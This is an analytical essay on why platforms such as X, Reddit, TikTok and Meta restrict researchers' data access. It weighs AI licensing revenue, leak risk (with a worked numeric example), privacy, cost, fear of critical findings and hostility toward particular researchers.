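A company that sells posts wants as many paying customers as possible and worries mainly that somebody will get the posts without paying. Reddit doesn't object to Google holding its posts, as long as Google pays. Huffman told reporters in May 2024 that anyone crawling Reddit would need "some sort of agreement" (Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024)). That summer Reddit blocked most automated crawlers. In June 2025 it sued the AI developer Anthropic, accusing it of scraping the site more than a hundred thousand times after claiming to have stopped. Columbia Journalism Review reports that by August Reddit had also blocked the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public library of old web pages, from most of the site, because AI companies could have scraped the archived copies instead.

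A platform with its own AI assistant may turn down even a generous offer for its posts. If a rival offers $60 million a year for a live feed, the platform should refuse if the feed would let the rival's assistant win customers worth $100 million a year to the platform. It should accept if its own assistant has few users to lose. This is probably why Reddit, which had no general chatbot to protect, sold access to its posts to Google and OpenAI, while Meta has no publicly known deal of that kind.

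A platform also tends to lose exclusive use of its posts with the first sale. Once Google has a live feed of Reddit, Reddit Answers no longer has material that nobody else has, and withholding the feed from OpenAI would only lose Reddit a second fee. A platform that has sold to one large AI developer therefore has good reason to sell to the others, and one that wants exclusivity has to refuse them all.

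A platform can also license its posts for one use and forbid another. X's ordinary API terms let a customer analyse posts, with X's approval, but not train a large model on them. A shoe company can pay to find out what people think of its shoes, but it may not use the posts to build a competitor to Grok. This restriction is hard to enforce because X can't easily see whether downloaded posts have ended up in a model's training data, so it has to rely on the contract and on limiting how much each customer can download.

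Sellers and keepers thus have different reasons to worry about the same thing, a complete copy outside their control.

### How much of the data is still exclusive

Many complete or partial copies of platforms' posts already exist. Pushshift's copy of Reddit, for example, runs up to May 2023. If Reddit had added a billion posts and comments every quarter since then, as it did in mid-2026, about 13 billion of its 26 billion would be new. The real number is probably lower because Reddit was smaller in 2023, so at least half of the archive already existed when people could copy it freely.

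A developer that copied Reddit in 2022 can train each new model on that copy, which removes much of the training advantage a platform could gain by closing its archive now. The developer may lack legal permission, and a licence for old posts is partly a way to buy it. Older posts may even be better for training, since people wrote nearly all of them before chatbots became common. Social Media Today questions whether X's stream of posts is as good a selling point as SpaceX believes, given concerns that bots and political influence operations dominate it.

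Old copies are much less useful for retrieval. At 350 million posts a day, X gains about 128 billion a year, and a copy from 2023 contains none of the posts added since. But the daily volume may not be growing. Social Media Today points out that X reported 500 million posts a day in 2023, although it isn't clear whether the two figures count the same things.

Keeping new posts exclusive also means losing some of the readers that platforms need, because scrapers can usually collect anything that a visitor can read without an account. A login wall makes scraping harder, but it turns away casual readers and stops search engines from sending new ones.

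### Do these posts make a model better?

The prices paid for data don't show how much a platform gains by keeping posts for its own AI. Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly announced deals for data ranging from news to images, and found that 57 disclosed no amount. The known amounts mostly come from private negotiations in which the buyer may also be paying to avoid a lawsuit. Jia and colleagues also argue that a dataset has no single value, because its usefulness depends on what the model is for. For example, a collection of arguments about football tactics might help a chatbot sound natural but not help it answer chemistry questions.

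They also describe a way to measure that usefulness. A developer trains small models on samples of a dataset, records how much their performance on a chosen task improves, and uses the results to predict how much a large model would gain from training on all of it. These predictions can fail when the task or the type of model changes, but they would still be far better evidence than a company's opinion of its own data. Neither SpaceX nor Reddit appears to have published such a test. SpaceX's statement to investors that X's posts set Grok apart is a belief, and it appears in a document written to sell shares.

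Grok's record gives little support to the belief that exclusive posts are a decisive advantage. If they were, Grok should have one of the strongest positions in the industry. But the market strategist Cory Johnson says in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) that SpaceX has computing capacity to rent out because Grok "has not impressed" in a competitive market. SpaceX's AI division took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists computing leases and the purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, among the reasons alongside Grok. Two of the division's largest reported computing customers, Anthropic and Google, build models that compete with Grok.

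This is only one case, and Grok might have done worse without X. SpaceX itself tells investors that the main limits on AI's growth are physical, namely chips, data centres and electricity. It has an interest in saying so because it sells computing power, but its spending is consistent with the claim. In 2025 it spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings for its AI division.

Anthropic has built leading models without owning a social network, which suggests that developers don't need exclusive access to social media posts. But if Reddit's accusation is true, Anthropic went to some trouble to get Reddit's posts, which suggests that such text is still useful for training.

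AI search products cite Reddit often, which is evidence that they use it heavily for retrieval, but citation counts don't show how much worse the answers would be without it. Measuring that would require asking the same product the same questions with and without access to Reddit. The companies that could most easily run this test are also negotiating the price of Reddit's data.

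## Why would a platform refuse researchers who would never buy the data?

A university team that can't afford X's $42,000-a-month plan wouldn't buy it anyway, so X would lose no sale by giving the team a free copy of the posts it wanted. The companies that pay for data would still have theirs. On this reasoning, a platform has no commercial motive to refuse.

This reasoning leaves out what can happen to the copy afterwards. Economists call a good "excludable" if its owner can stop people who haven't paid from using it. A cinema seat is excludable because staff check tickets at the door. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas explain that data are only partly excludable, because a seller can restrict access but anyone who gets access can easily make a copy.

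### Free copies can reach paying customers

Honest researchers can leak data too. Many journals encourage authors to publish the data behind a paper. A doctoral student who puts four million posts in a public repository so that others can check her thesis also gives them to every AI developer that finds the file. The platform can't cut off those developers as it would a subscriber who stops paying, because they have their own copies and it doesn't know who they are.

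A leaked archive of a platform's posts would lower the price the platform could charge for them, because buyers could use the free copy instead. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe how public collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, hold down prices in private data markets in the same way.

Even a genuine customer can't judge a dataset without examining it, and examining it gives the customer a chance to copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. A platform that worries about showing samples to a company with $60 million to spend will worry at least as much about giving a university the whole archive for free.

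### Free access can weaken a claim to scarcity

Giving researchers a free copy could cost the platform money even if the copy never leaked. In a price negotiation, an AI developer could ask why it should pay millions for posts that 500 universities get for nothing. In a lawsuit against a scraper, a platform may want to show that it controls access and that unpaid copying cost it a sale. The scraper's lawyers could point to the researchers who got the same posts free.

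This is probably the weakest of the commercial reasons. A platform can give universities free access and still charge AI developers. If a developer objects, the platform can point to a contract that limits universities to non-commercial research. Reddit evidently thought it could do both. When it announced its licence with Google in 2024, it said that API access "remains free for non-commercial usage under our published threshold", according to BetaNews' *Google can now train AI with Reddit posts*. Later that year it began requiring a contract for any commercial use and promised researchers a separate route, according to ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy*.

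### Platforms struggle to tell researchers from customers

Price discrimination means charging different customers different prices for the same thing, as railways do with student fares. In principle, a platform could charge AI developers millions and universities nothing, and still earn as much from the developers as before.

Charging different groups different prices works only if the seller can tell the groups apart and stop the cheaper version from reaching people who would pay full price. A railway can check a student card, and a ticket is worthless after the journey. A dataset, however, keeps its value after a researcher has used it, and a university address does not reliably show who will benefit. Some professors run start-ups, and some doctoral students work part-time at AI companies. An academic created the quiz app at the centre of the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

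The law can make posing as a researcher more attractive to companies. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) explains that EU copyright law lets qualifying research organisations override some platform restrictions on collecting data, while companies remain bound by them. A company could therefore gain from working through a university, though that doesn't show how many do.

Checking applicants takes staff time, and researchers with free access bring in no revenue to cover it. TikTok's *Research Tools*, the company's current guide for applicants, requires researchers to "be independent of commercial interests", disclose their funding and provide evidence of an ethical review. Doctoral students also need a letter from a professor. TikTok says a decision typically takes up to four weeks.

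A seller that can't tell its customers apart can offer a poorer version at a lower price and let them choose, as streaming services do with their advertising-supported plans. Reddit's free API has a similar effect, whether or not the company intended it. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, part of its 2026 audit, found that the API doesn't let researchers extract all public content, and that the number of posts it returned for the same search changed with the sort order. An incomplete sample is of little use to a company that wants the whole archive, but it also makes it hard for researchers to measure how common something is.

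X sorts customers by project size. In the agreement for its pay-per-use plan, X describes its cheaper plans as suitable for hobbyists, prototypes and apps with few users. Anyone who goes beyond that must apply for an Enterprise plan, and X can suspend their account until they do. The agreement has no separate plan for academic research, so a large study would fall under much the same rules as a large business.

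Some researchers can pay for data, and a platform that offered them free access would lose those sales. Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, compared three sources of data on the same TikTok comedians. They bought the first dataset in March 2023 from Analisa.io, a commercial analytics service, before TikTok opened its research API to European academics. They collected the second through that free API in April 2024. TikTok may have earned nothing from the first dataset, but the purchase shows that at least some academics will pay when they have no free alternative.

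### Unsold data may be worth more later

A platform that refuses researchers today can still share its archive next year, but it can't take the archive back once it has handed it over. That is a reason to wait when nobody knows what the data will be worth, even if the company's best guess is that it will never sell. In 2019 few platforms would have expected an AI developer to pay $60 million a year for forum posts, and any copies they gave away then were still in circulation when AI developers began buying.

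Investors' hopes for future licences strengthen the motive. Social Media Today linked Reddit's tighter data policy in 2024 partly to its stock market listing.

The problem with this reason is that a company could use it to refuse everyone forever, since almost any data might become valuable one day. Research mainly benefits voters, parents and regulators, who don't pay the platform for those benefits. A small chance of a future sale can therefore be worth more to the company financially than a large benefit to the public.

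### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the licence income is close to Reddit's. A platform earns $130 million a year from licences and gives free copies of its posts to 500 research teams. Each team has a 0.1 percent chance a year of leaking its copy. A leak would cut licence income by 20 percent, or $26 million, because some buyers would use the leaked copy or demand a lower price.

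Each team has a 0.999 chance of not leaking, so the chance that none of the 500 leaks is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent. That leaves about a 39 percent chance of at least one leak. Multiplying that by $26 million gives an expected, or average, loss of about $10.2 million a year. The platform would lose nothing in most years and $26 million in about two years out of five.

If the platform ends free access and 20 of the teams agree to pay $5,000 a month, it collects $1.2 million a year. With so few teams holding the data, the chance of a leak falls to about 2 percent.

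Alternatively, the platform could give all 500 teams free access to a secure environment, a computer system where they can analyse the posts but not take them away. If that cuts each team's chance of a leak to 0.01 percent, the expected loss falls to about $1.3 million.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one leak | Expected loss per year | Fees per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 teams download posts free | 39% | $10.2 million | none |
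| 20 teams pay to download posts | 2% | $0.5 million | $1.2 million |
| 500 teams use a secure environment free | 5% | $1.3 million | none |

The risk to the platform's other contracts matters much more here than the fees researchers might pay. Each free download adds an average of about $20,000 a year to the platform's expected losses, even though none of the 500 teams would have bought a licence.

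The result depends heavily on the assumption that a leak would cut income by 20 percent. If AI developers can already get the same posts from an old archive, a scraper or another seller, the expected loss is zero however many teams have copies. If a leak would cut income by only 2 percent, the expected loss is about $1 million, less than the 20 paying teams bring in.

For Reddit posts written before May 2023, the true figure is probably close to zero, because Pushshift's copies already exist. The risk of a leak therefore gives Reddit little reason to refuse a historian who wants posts from 2015. A leaked file also can't replace a live feed, so 20 percent is probably too high for any platform that mainly sells posts for retrieval.

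The example also assumes that leaks are independent, meaning that one team's leak doesn't make another's more likely. If all the teams stored their data with the same careless supplier, their leaks would tend to happen together, which would lower both the chance of at least one leak in a given year and the expected loss. Finally, the example counts only one year of lost income, however many leaks occur. If licence income stayed 20 percent lower for three years, the expected loss would triple to about $31 million.

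### Bans on training models

Platforms also use contracts to reduce these risks. The most direct method is to forbid researchers the use that AI developers pay for.

X (2025) kept its ban on using posts to train large AI models when it updated its developer agreement in October 2025. X's *Restricted use cases*, a guide to the same rules, adds "with the exception of Grok". The ban's scope is unclear because X words it differently elsewhere. A summary for developers prohibits using X's data "to train ML [machine learning] models", which would also cover much smaller models. The standard contract for Enterprise customers bans any use of posts "for machine learning or Artificial Intelligence", so a company that pays $42,000 a month faces a wider ban than a developer who signs the ordinary agreement.

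Social scientists use machine learning mostly to sort posts. A team studying hate speech might label 5,000 posts by hand, train a model on 4,000 of them and test it on the other 1,000. If the model's labels match the human ones often enough, the team can use it to classify five million more posts. Such a model can't hold a conversation or compete with Grok. The ordinary agreement probably allows researchers to build a small model from scratch, but it may not allow them to fine-tune an existing language model. The summary allows neither. A cautious university lawyer would probably follow the strictest version.

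Reddit added its own restriction in 2023. Its API terms forbade training a model on users' content "without the express permission of rightsholders", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Rightsholders would normally include the people who wrote the posts, so a study of 50,000 users could need 50,000 permissions. A University of Bath press release about a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, published by Lab Manager as *Study Warns API Restrictions by Social Media Platforms Threaten Research*, says that Reddit data had been crucial for training models to test how well they predict an outcome. For example, a psychologist might test whether changes in how people write predict that they will leave a support forum.

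These bans are broader than platforms need to protect their data licensing business. A platform could forbid training only for models that generate text, or let academics train models that they don't sell.

### Bans on sharing datasets

To check a published finding, other researchers need the same data. They usually can't get it from the original authors because X's *Developer Policy* states that "the best place to get X Content is directly from X." Researchers may instead share post IDs, the numbers that identify individual posts. Recipients use these to look up the posts through X's API, a step called rehydration.

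Anyone who wants to check a study by rehydrating its dataset also has to pay the platform for access. At the June 2024 price of X's Pro plan, looking up the 4.5 million posts in the Vosoughi team's study would take five months and cost $25,000. Even then, the new dataset wouldn't match the original, because X's API no longer supplies posts that have been removed.

X's rules for sharing posts differ between two of its documents. The Developer Policy lets academics share post IDs only for non-commercial research that X has approved in writing, or for peer review of such research. *Restricted use cases* lets them share an unlimited number of IDs. The Developer Policy limits the sharing of complete posts to 500 per person per day, while *Restricted use cases* allows 50,000. Sharing a dataset of 4.5 million posts would take more than 24 years under the first limit and 90 days under the second.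 *Restricted use cases* also tells developers not to put complete posts in a public repository, where other scientists would look for them.

X's rules are stricter for researchers who get access under the EU's Digital Services Act. These researchers may not share the data, or anything derived from it, with anyone not named in their approved application, unless the law allows or requires it. They normally couldn't share this material with a journal's reviewer.

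TikTok also bars researchers from sharing data, according to *The Problem with TikTok’s New Researcher API Is Not TikTok*, from CSMaP, New York University's social media research centre. TikTok currently tells collaborators at different organisations to apply separately.

Such rules are especially harmful when the platform's own data may be wrong. Bai and Gu found that TikTok's research API gave systematically lower view counts, but higher comment and share counts, than they saw when they checked videos by hand. It also supplied transcripts for only about a tenth of the videos. If two teams reach different conclusions about TikTok, they need to compare their raw data to find out whether the people they studied behaved differently or the API gave them different numbers.

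### Duties to refresh or delete

A platform can make a copy of its data less valuable by requiring the holder to keep it up to date. X requires developers to delete or change any stored post that has been deleted or changed on X, as soon as reasonably possible, or within 24 hours if X or the account's owner asks.

The research terms TikTok published in 2023 went further, requiring researchers to refresh their data "at least every fifteen days" and delete whatever was no longer available, according to Lab Manager. *The TikTok API*, an undated guide from UCSB's DREAM Lab, describes the same rule. A paper that takes a year from data collection to publication would need about 24 refreshes, and each one could change its results. YouTube had a similar 30-day rule, which is impossible to reconcile with normal standards for keeping research data, according to Tech Policy Press' *TikTok's API Guidelines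 Are a Minefield for Researchers*.

Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that users of three popular personal-advice forums on Reddit deleted roughly half of their submissions. Most did so within the first week, so a dataset collected a month after the posts appeared would later lose far fewer posts to deletion than one collected live. But the deleted posts are unlikely to be a random half. If people tend to delete their most embarrassing questions, a study of the remaining posts will make the forum look tamer than it was.

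The rule also covers posts that the platform itself removes. Suppose a team identifies 2,000 accounts that seem to belong to a foreign influence campaign, and X suspends them all. X's policy would then require the team to delete the posts it used as evidence, and nobody else could get them through the API.

Deletion rules protect users, and platforms impose them on paying customers too. Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* quotes Reddit's requirement that its licensees respect "users’ decisions to delete their content". The post also asks whether a company can remove a deleted post from a model that has already learned from it. A researcher with a table of posts can delete the matching row, so the rule is easier to enforce against a university than against an AI developer.

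X's power to end the agreement has a more clearly commercial effect, because it makes the researcher's access closer to a subscription than to owning a copy. X can terminate for any reason, and the researcher must then permanently delete everything. Researchers therefore can't promise a journal that they will still have the data in five years. If X asks for proof of deletion, such as a screenshot, the researcher has ten business days to supply it. X may also inspect a researcher's records, normally no more than once a year.

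### Review before publication

The UCSB guide also describes a TikTok rule that researchers must send the company their work at least 30 days before publication, "for courtesy". The guide doesn't mention any right for TikTok to block a paper. Advance notice could help TikTok spot a dataset attached to an article, but it also gives the company a month to prepare a response to unfavorable findings.

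X's Developer Policy requires "express written permission from X", not just notice, before anyone publishes findings about content or behaviour that breaks X's rules. Read literally, that covers most research on spam, bots and harassment. X says that the policy's limits on redistributing posts don't apply to researchers using the Digital Services Act, but it states no such exception for this clause.

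X's permission rule protects the company from unwelcome findings, or at least lets it decide which ones people may publish. The risk of leaks can't explain the rule, because a paper reporting that 8 percent of replies to female politicians were abusive contains nothing an AI developer could train on.

### What the theory predicts

If platforms refuse researchers mainly to protect the value of their data, they should usually prefer charging for access to closing it completely. In the worked example, one team adds about $26,000 a year in expected losses and pays $60,000 in fees, so the platform gains by selling to it. Once licence income passes $300 million a year, the expected loss from one team exceeds its fees, and the platform would have to raise its price or turn the team away.

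Platforms should also be willing to offer free access in a secure environment that copies of the data can't leave. In the example, this cuts the expected loss per team to about $2,500, not counting the cost of running the environment. A platform would still need a reason to accept that loss, such as goodwill or a legal duty, but a modest one would be enough.

Reddit and TikTok have both moved in this direction. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes Reddit for Research, a programme for academics. OpenMined, which specialises in privacy technology, is helping to build a system that lets academics analyse Reddit's data for non-commercial purposes.

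TikTok sends researchers from non-academic nonprofits to its Virtual Compute Environment. TikTok's *Getting Started* says they first test their queries on random samples of up to 5,000 records a day. They then submit a program that TikTok runs on all its public data, and TikTok checks that the results contain only totals and averages before releasing them.

This security makes research slower and its results less certain. KInIT's *Exploring TikTok's Virtual Compute Environment (VCE)*, a critical review by a Slovak research institute, reports that TikTok's manual checks of the programs delay research by days or weeks, and that TikTok gives little explanation when it rejects one. Researchers also have trouble validating their findings because they never receive the full records. A team that gets a surprising average can't go through the individual videos to see whether a few odd ones caused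 it.

The theory's third prediction is that platforms will tighten access when they begin licensing data, or shortly before. A platform with no licence income and no plans to sell has no sales to lose from a leak. Once it starts preparing its first contract, free copies could lower the price it can charge. The theory predicts similar timing for a platform that builds its own AI product, because a leak could then help a competitor.

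The restrictions should also fall mainly on data that AI developers want, such as large volumes of recent text. An archive showing who paid for each political advert has little value for training a chatbot, so a platform that makes such an archive hard to use must have some other reason.

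## Is money the real reason?

A platform may refuse researchers data to protect what it earns from that data, but it may also have other motives: privacy and legal liability, the cost of supplying data, fear of damaging findings, or hostility to particular researchers. All of these can involve money. A leak can lead to a fine, servers are expensive, and a report on hate speech can drive advertisers away. The commercial explanation is the narrower claim that platforms refuse researchers mainly because they can make money by selling posts to AI developers and other buyers or by using them in their own AI products.

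Companies rarely publish the discussions behind these decisions. Outsiders can still look for evidence of a platform's motive in which applicants it refuses and which safeguards it accepts, since both should vary with the motive.

### What X told the European Commission

X itself has partly given the commercial explanation. In July 2024 the European Commission told X of its preliminary view that the company was breaking EU rules on research access. X replied with a long list of arguments, which the Commission summarised in its December 2025 decision.

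Several of X's arguments were commercial. X said outsiders could use public data to gain a commercial or strategic advantage, and cited EU law on trade secrets and World Trade Organization rules on unfair competition. It said paying for research data was so normal that funders offered grants for it. The one grant it cited would have covered about six weeks of X's $5,000-a-month Pro plan. X also said scraping could cause "lost revenue from developers who might otherwise purchase legitimate API Access".

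Other arguments were about cost and privacy. X said that scrapers send "millions or even billions of requests", which strain its servers and disrupt the site for ordinary users. Scraping could also lead to fake accounts, spam and real-time surveillance, and people posing as researchers might pass data to businesses or hostile governments.

X made these arguments as a litigant, more than a year after it ended free academic access. Lawyers tend to list every point that might persuade a regulator or a court, whether or not it influenced the original decision. Mentioning lost revenue also supported X's claim that compulsory access would interfere with its property and its freedom to do business, so the remark was not an admission of motive. The reply shows that X considers data revenue a legitimate reason to restrict access, but it doesn't show how much that reason mattered in 2023.

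The Commission went further and concluded that X must be using its scraping ban to push researchers towards its paid API. It pointed out that X could lift the ban for qualified researchers alone and developers would still have to pay, yet X cited lost revenue. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because X also said that some applicants hide commercial interests. If X can't reliably tell researchers from customers, it could lose sales even under a narrow exemption.

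Fees from researchers can't have been worth much to X. By May 2024, it had approved 12 projects for free access under the EU rules. If all 12 had paid for Pro for a year, X would have earned $720,000, less than 1 percent of the $88 million increase in its data licensing revenue in 2025. Ten times as many projects would have brought in about $7 million. If money explains X's refusals, X must mainly have been protecting its sales to other customers.

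X's treatment of data that researchers had already collected is better evidence of a commercial motive than anything its lawyers wrote. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X sent some researchers notices telling them to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. X spends nothing to serve a file that is already on a university's computer, so the demand can't have been about server costs. Payment wouldn't have protected users' privacy either. The demand makes sense if X wanted to be paid for the copies or to take free ones out of circulation.

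### Privacy and legal liability

Sharing posts exposes people who never agreed to take part in a study. Even public posts can be sensitive in bulk, because five years of someone's posts might reveal an illness that one complaint about a headache would not. X made a similar point to the Commission, and added that datasets can include posts that users have since deleted or that a court has ordered removed. If a researcher misuses the data, users and regulators will blame the platform, as they blamed Facebook over Cambridge Analytica.

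Privacy explains Facebook's restrictions of 2018 much better than data sales do. Facebook announced them within weeks of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, years before AI developers began paying for posts. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, later said there had been "quite a lot of retrenchment" after the scandal, according to Axios' *Meta shuts down data tool widely used by journalists* (2024). In *After the ‘APIcalypse’* (2019), Bruns pointed out that the restrictions particularly affected studies of abuse, hate speech, trolling and disinformation. Facebook may have welcomed that effect, but the effect alone doesn't show that Facebook intended it.

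Privacy also seems to have delayed a research project that Facebook had agreed to support. In 2018 the company promised a large dataset to Social Science One, which brokers data for academics without giving Facebook control over their findings. Facebook delivered it nearly two years later, according to Axios' *Facebook finally gives researchers access to promised data* (2020). Gary King of Harvard University, a co-founder of the project, said Facebook had unintentionally promised too much and then run into privacy and regulatory obstacles (Times Higher Education's *Researchers concerned as tech giants choke off access to data*). King had a stake in the project's reputation, but he was also waiting for the data, so his account deserves some weight.

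If privacy is a company's main concern, it should be as careful with paying customers as with academics, and more willing to share when an applicant offers better safeguards. *6 principles for independent research in a digital world* (Lancieri, Peukert and Tucker, 2026) points to the US Census Bureau as a model. Researchers who want its most sensitive records may have to pass background checks, complete training and work in a secure room. The bureau mostly examines their methods, not whether it will like their conclusions.

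X, by contrast, sold its customers all the data it gave approved researchers, in the same detail, and a hostile government can easily afford a subscription. X's standard rejection email invited applicants to look at its paid plans, which it shouldn't have done if it thought they were too risky to be given the posts for free. Only a small share of the rejections mentioned privacy, security or confidentiality, and X's templates had no standard wording for those concerns.

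Researchers have to accept X's terms, just as paying customers have to sign a contract that X can enforce, so the evidence counts heavily against privacy as X's main reason. But that evidence comes from a regulator that was building a case, and the case isn't over. Musk is trying to overturn the resulting €120 million fine, with support from the US government, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

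Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Facebook cited privacy when it restricted researchers' data, yet gave private companies less restricted data for free. They rely on a short 2020 article in *Nature* by Simon Hegelich, a critic of Facebook's work with Social Science One. If Hegelich is right, privacy can't fully explain how Facebook treated researchers, but neither can a wish to sell the data, because Facebook wasn't charging those companies.

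### The cost of supplying data

A company that offers researchers an API has to maintain it, fix its errors, answer questions and review applications. If researchers don't pay for access, the company bears the whole cost. Scraping can cost the company even more because scrapers request pages designed for human visitors. X told the Commission that its API handles large numbers of automated requests much better than its website does.

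The cost of serving scrapers is a good reason to keep them off the website, but it is also a good reason to let researchers use the API. A company that cared mainly about cost would direct researchers to the API and charge them roughly what it spends on serving them. X instead banned scraping, ended free API access and charged researchers the same prices as businesses.

The number of posts involved was also small. Under the EU rules, X let each approved project download 1 million posts a month. Twelve projects using their full allowance would have downloaded 12 million posts a month, about as many as X's users publish in 50 minutes at the rate SpaceX reported in 2026. X probably spent more on reviewing applications than on sending the posts.

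Cost may have mattered more when Twitter first closed its academic programme. The company was short of money, and the former employee who spoke to Reuters mentioned cutting costs as well as raising revenue. The programme also needed staff, as Twitter employees regularly presented the API at academic conferences and the company offered free courses on how to use it.

Meta cited limited resources when it closed CrowdTangle, its free tool for following public posts. In its FAQ for the tool's users, Meta said the closure would let it focus on the replacement, the Meta Content Library. Running one tool instead of two saves money, but that doesn't explain why Meta barred many CrowdTangle users from the new one.

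### Fear of damaging findings

Research can show that a product harms people, and that evidence can lead to lawsuits, new laws or a loss of advertisers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology companies with tobacco and asbestos manufacturers, which concealed research on the harm their products did. A company can fear such research even if it believes its product is safe, because it may expect outsiders to misread incomplete data and journalists to repeat their mistakes. In Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*, Alice Marwick of the University of North Carolina said that most platforms see "no upside" in letting researchers examine their data.

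A company with this motive should be strictest about embarrassing subjects and people likely to publicise what they find. It should care much less whether a dataset might reach an AI developer.

CrowdTangle is the best documented case. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, created a Twitter account that used the tool to list Facebook's top performers by likes, comments and shares. Right-wing commentators and news outlets usually dominated the lists, and people cited them in arguments about whether Facebook's algorithms were making American politics more polarised.

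Facebook objected that engagement isn't the same as reach, the number of people who see a post. This was a fair point, since a political post can attract 50,000 angry comments while far more people watch a cooking video and say nothing. But outsiders couldn't make a list based on reach because only Facebook's staff had the data.

In July 2021 Roose reported that some employees had argued for publishing reach data and lost, and that Facebook was splitting up the CrowdTangle team. Current and former employees told him that executives cared more about the perception that Facebook amplified harmful content than about whether it did. A spokesperson replied that the company was moving CrowdTangle into its transparency team, according to Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy* (2021). Axios also suggested that Facebook might have a more innocent reason for withholding reach data, since people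 could use it to game the ranking system. That year Facebook began publishing its own reports on its most widely viewed content.

When Meta announced CrowdTangle's closure in March 2024, a spokesperson said that relying on the tool to study misinformation "may have caused confusion" because it didn't measure reach, according to Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes* (2024). Clegg said that CrowdTangle "was built for a wholly different purpose". Marwick disputed this, saying that Facebook employees had trained her and other academics to use CrowdTangle and had been enthusiastic about their research.

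Meta also gave legal and privacy reasons. Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024), a notice posted after the closure, says that the company designed the Content Library to meet new regulations and its own privacy and security standards. Privacy is a weak reason for closing a tool that covered only public posts, mostly from large pages and groups. The legal reason is more plausible. Nieman Lab reported that Meta had kept CrowdTangle running until it thought it could meet the EU's requirements without it. Meta may have been waiting until it had a better tool, or only the law may have kept the old one open.

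The rules for the new tool are better evidence of Meta's motives. Academics and nonprofits could apply, including journalists at nonprofit newsrooms, but commercial news organisations such as Roose's employer could not. Clegg suggested that journalists use commercial services such as NewsWhip and Sprout Social, which would keep their existing data connections with Meta. Meta may have excluded the newsrooms that had published embarrassing lists because it feared bad press. But it also excluded everyone else with commercial interests, perhaps to protect the value of the data.

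The timing is evidence against AI as the original cause, since Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meta has no publicly known contract to sell posts to AI developers. But by 2024 it was training its own models, and the new tool's ban on exporting data also helped keep posts away from Meta's competitors.

Meta is still selective about what it shares. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project in which Meta gives four laboratories data on teenage users but doesn't let them request the specific content those teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that "eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. The laboratories can't check that finding. Protecting children's privacy is a good reason to withhold individual posts, but Meta could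 have supplied the percentage of each teenager's feed that fell into each category of content.

The subjects of the projects X rejected also suggest a motive besides money. The Commission examined four rejections in depth, and at least three of the projects concerned misinformation or disinformation. In its internal notes on one project, X complained that it appeared to be only about misinformation. For another, X recorded no reasons before sending its standard refusal. If X had wanted only to stop posts from reaching AI developers, a project's subject shouldn't have mattered.

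X objected that four cases were too few, and that the Commission had picked rejections that looked especially weak. Both points are fair, so the four cases can't show how often X refused research on misinformation. X sent all four applicants the same generic explanation, so it may also have been looking for any reason to approve as few projects as possible.

The Commission also ruled against X over its archive of adverts, after criticising it as hard to search and unreliable. Demand for AI training data can't explain these flaws, since AI developers have little use for advert records. X may have wanted to avoid scrutiny of its advertisers, or it may not have spent much on a tool that earned it nothing.

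### Hostility to particular researchers

A company might accept independent research in general but see no reason to help certain groups. It may regard them as campaigners who break its terms, choose data to suit their conclusions and then urge advertisers to leave.

Musk has sued two small nonprofits whose research he disagreed with, according to Engadget. One, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, had reported a rise in hate speech on X. Stanford Law School's *It's the Best of Times, It's the Worst of Times* notes that a California court threw out that lawsuit in March 2024. Facebook clashed with New York University's Ad Observatory, which collected data without the company's permission. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say Facebook sued the project, but the article they cite describes a threat, not a lawsuit.

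These disputes show hostility to particular organisations, but that hostility can't explain why X ended free access for everyone. A linguist who studied regional slang lost access to the academic API, just as X's critics did. Hostility better explains why a platform would refuse one applicant while accepting another with a similar project.

Silverman describes a possible example. In early 2025, after weeks of correspondence, X rejected a request from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to study online reactions to Germany's elections. X gave no clear legal basis. Showing that X had singled out the institute would require comparing its application with similar ones that X approved. Outsiders can't do this because the public version of the Commission's decision hides the applicants' names and most details of their projects.

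### Why the motives are hard to separate

Closing an API can cut costs, remove a source of leaks, reduce legal risk and hinder critics all at once. If privacy and data sales would each have been enough to persuade a company to close its API, neither is "the real reason", because taking one away would not have changed the decision. A more useful question is whether the company would have made the same decision if nobody had wanted to buy its data. In 2018, Facebook almost certainly would have.

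People inside a company may also disagree. X rejected one team's application after the team had presented early findings to X's engineers, who confirmed in writing that the work was robust and useful. The engineers wanted to improve a product, while whoever rejected the application may have been thinking about legal obligations or bad publicity.

A platform's motives can also change. It may close an API because of a privacy scandal and keep it closed years later because the posts have become valuable.

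Public statements are a poor guide to companies' motives because they contain only the reasons companies choose to give. A regulator is more likely to sympathise with a company that wants to protect its users than with one that wants to avoid embarrassment. Lancieri and colleagues argue that companies have used general claims about privacy to escape public scrutiny. So privacy will tend to come up more often in official explanations than in the discussions that led to them.

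Rules meant to stop AI companies can also shut out researchers. Lancieri and colleagues note that AI developers often scrape data in the same legal grey areas as academics, and that platforms have responded with stricter terms and more closed sites. A platform that blocks all automated access to stop an AI company will also block a sociologist's scraper.

### Which motive fits each platform

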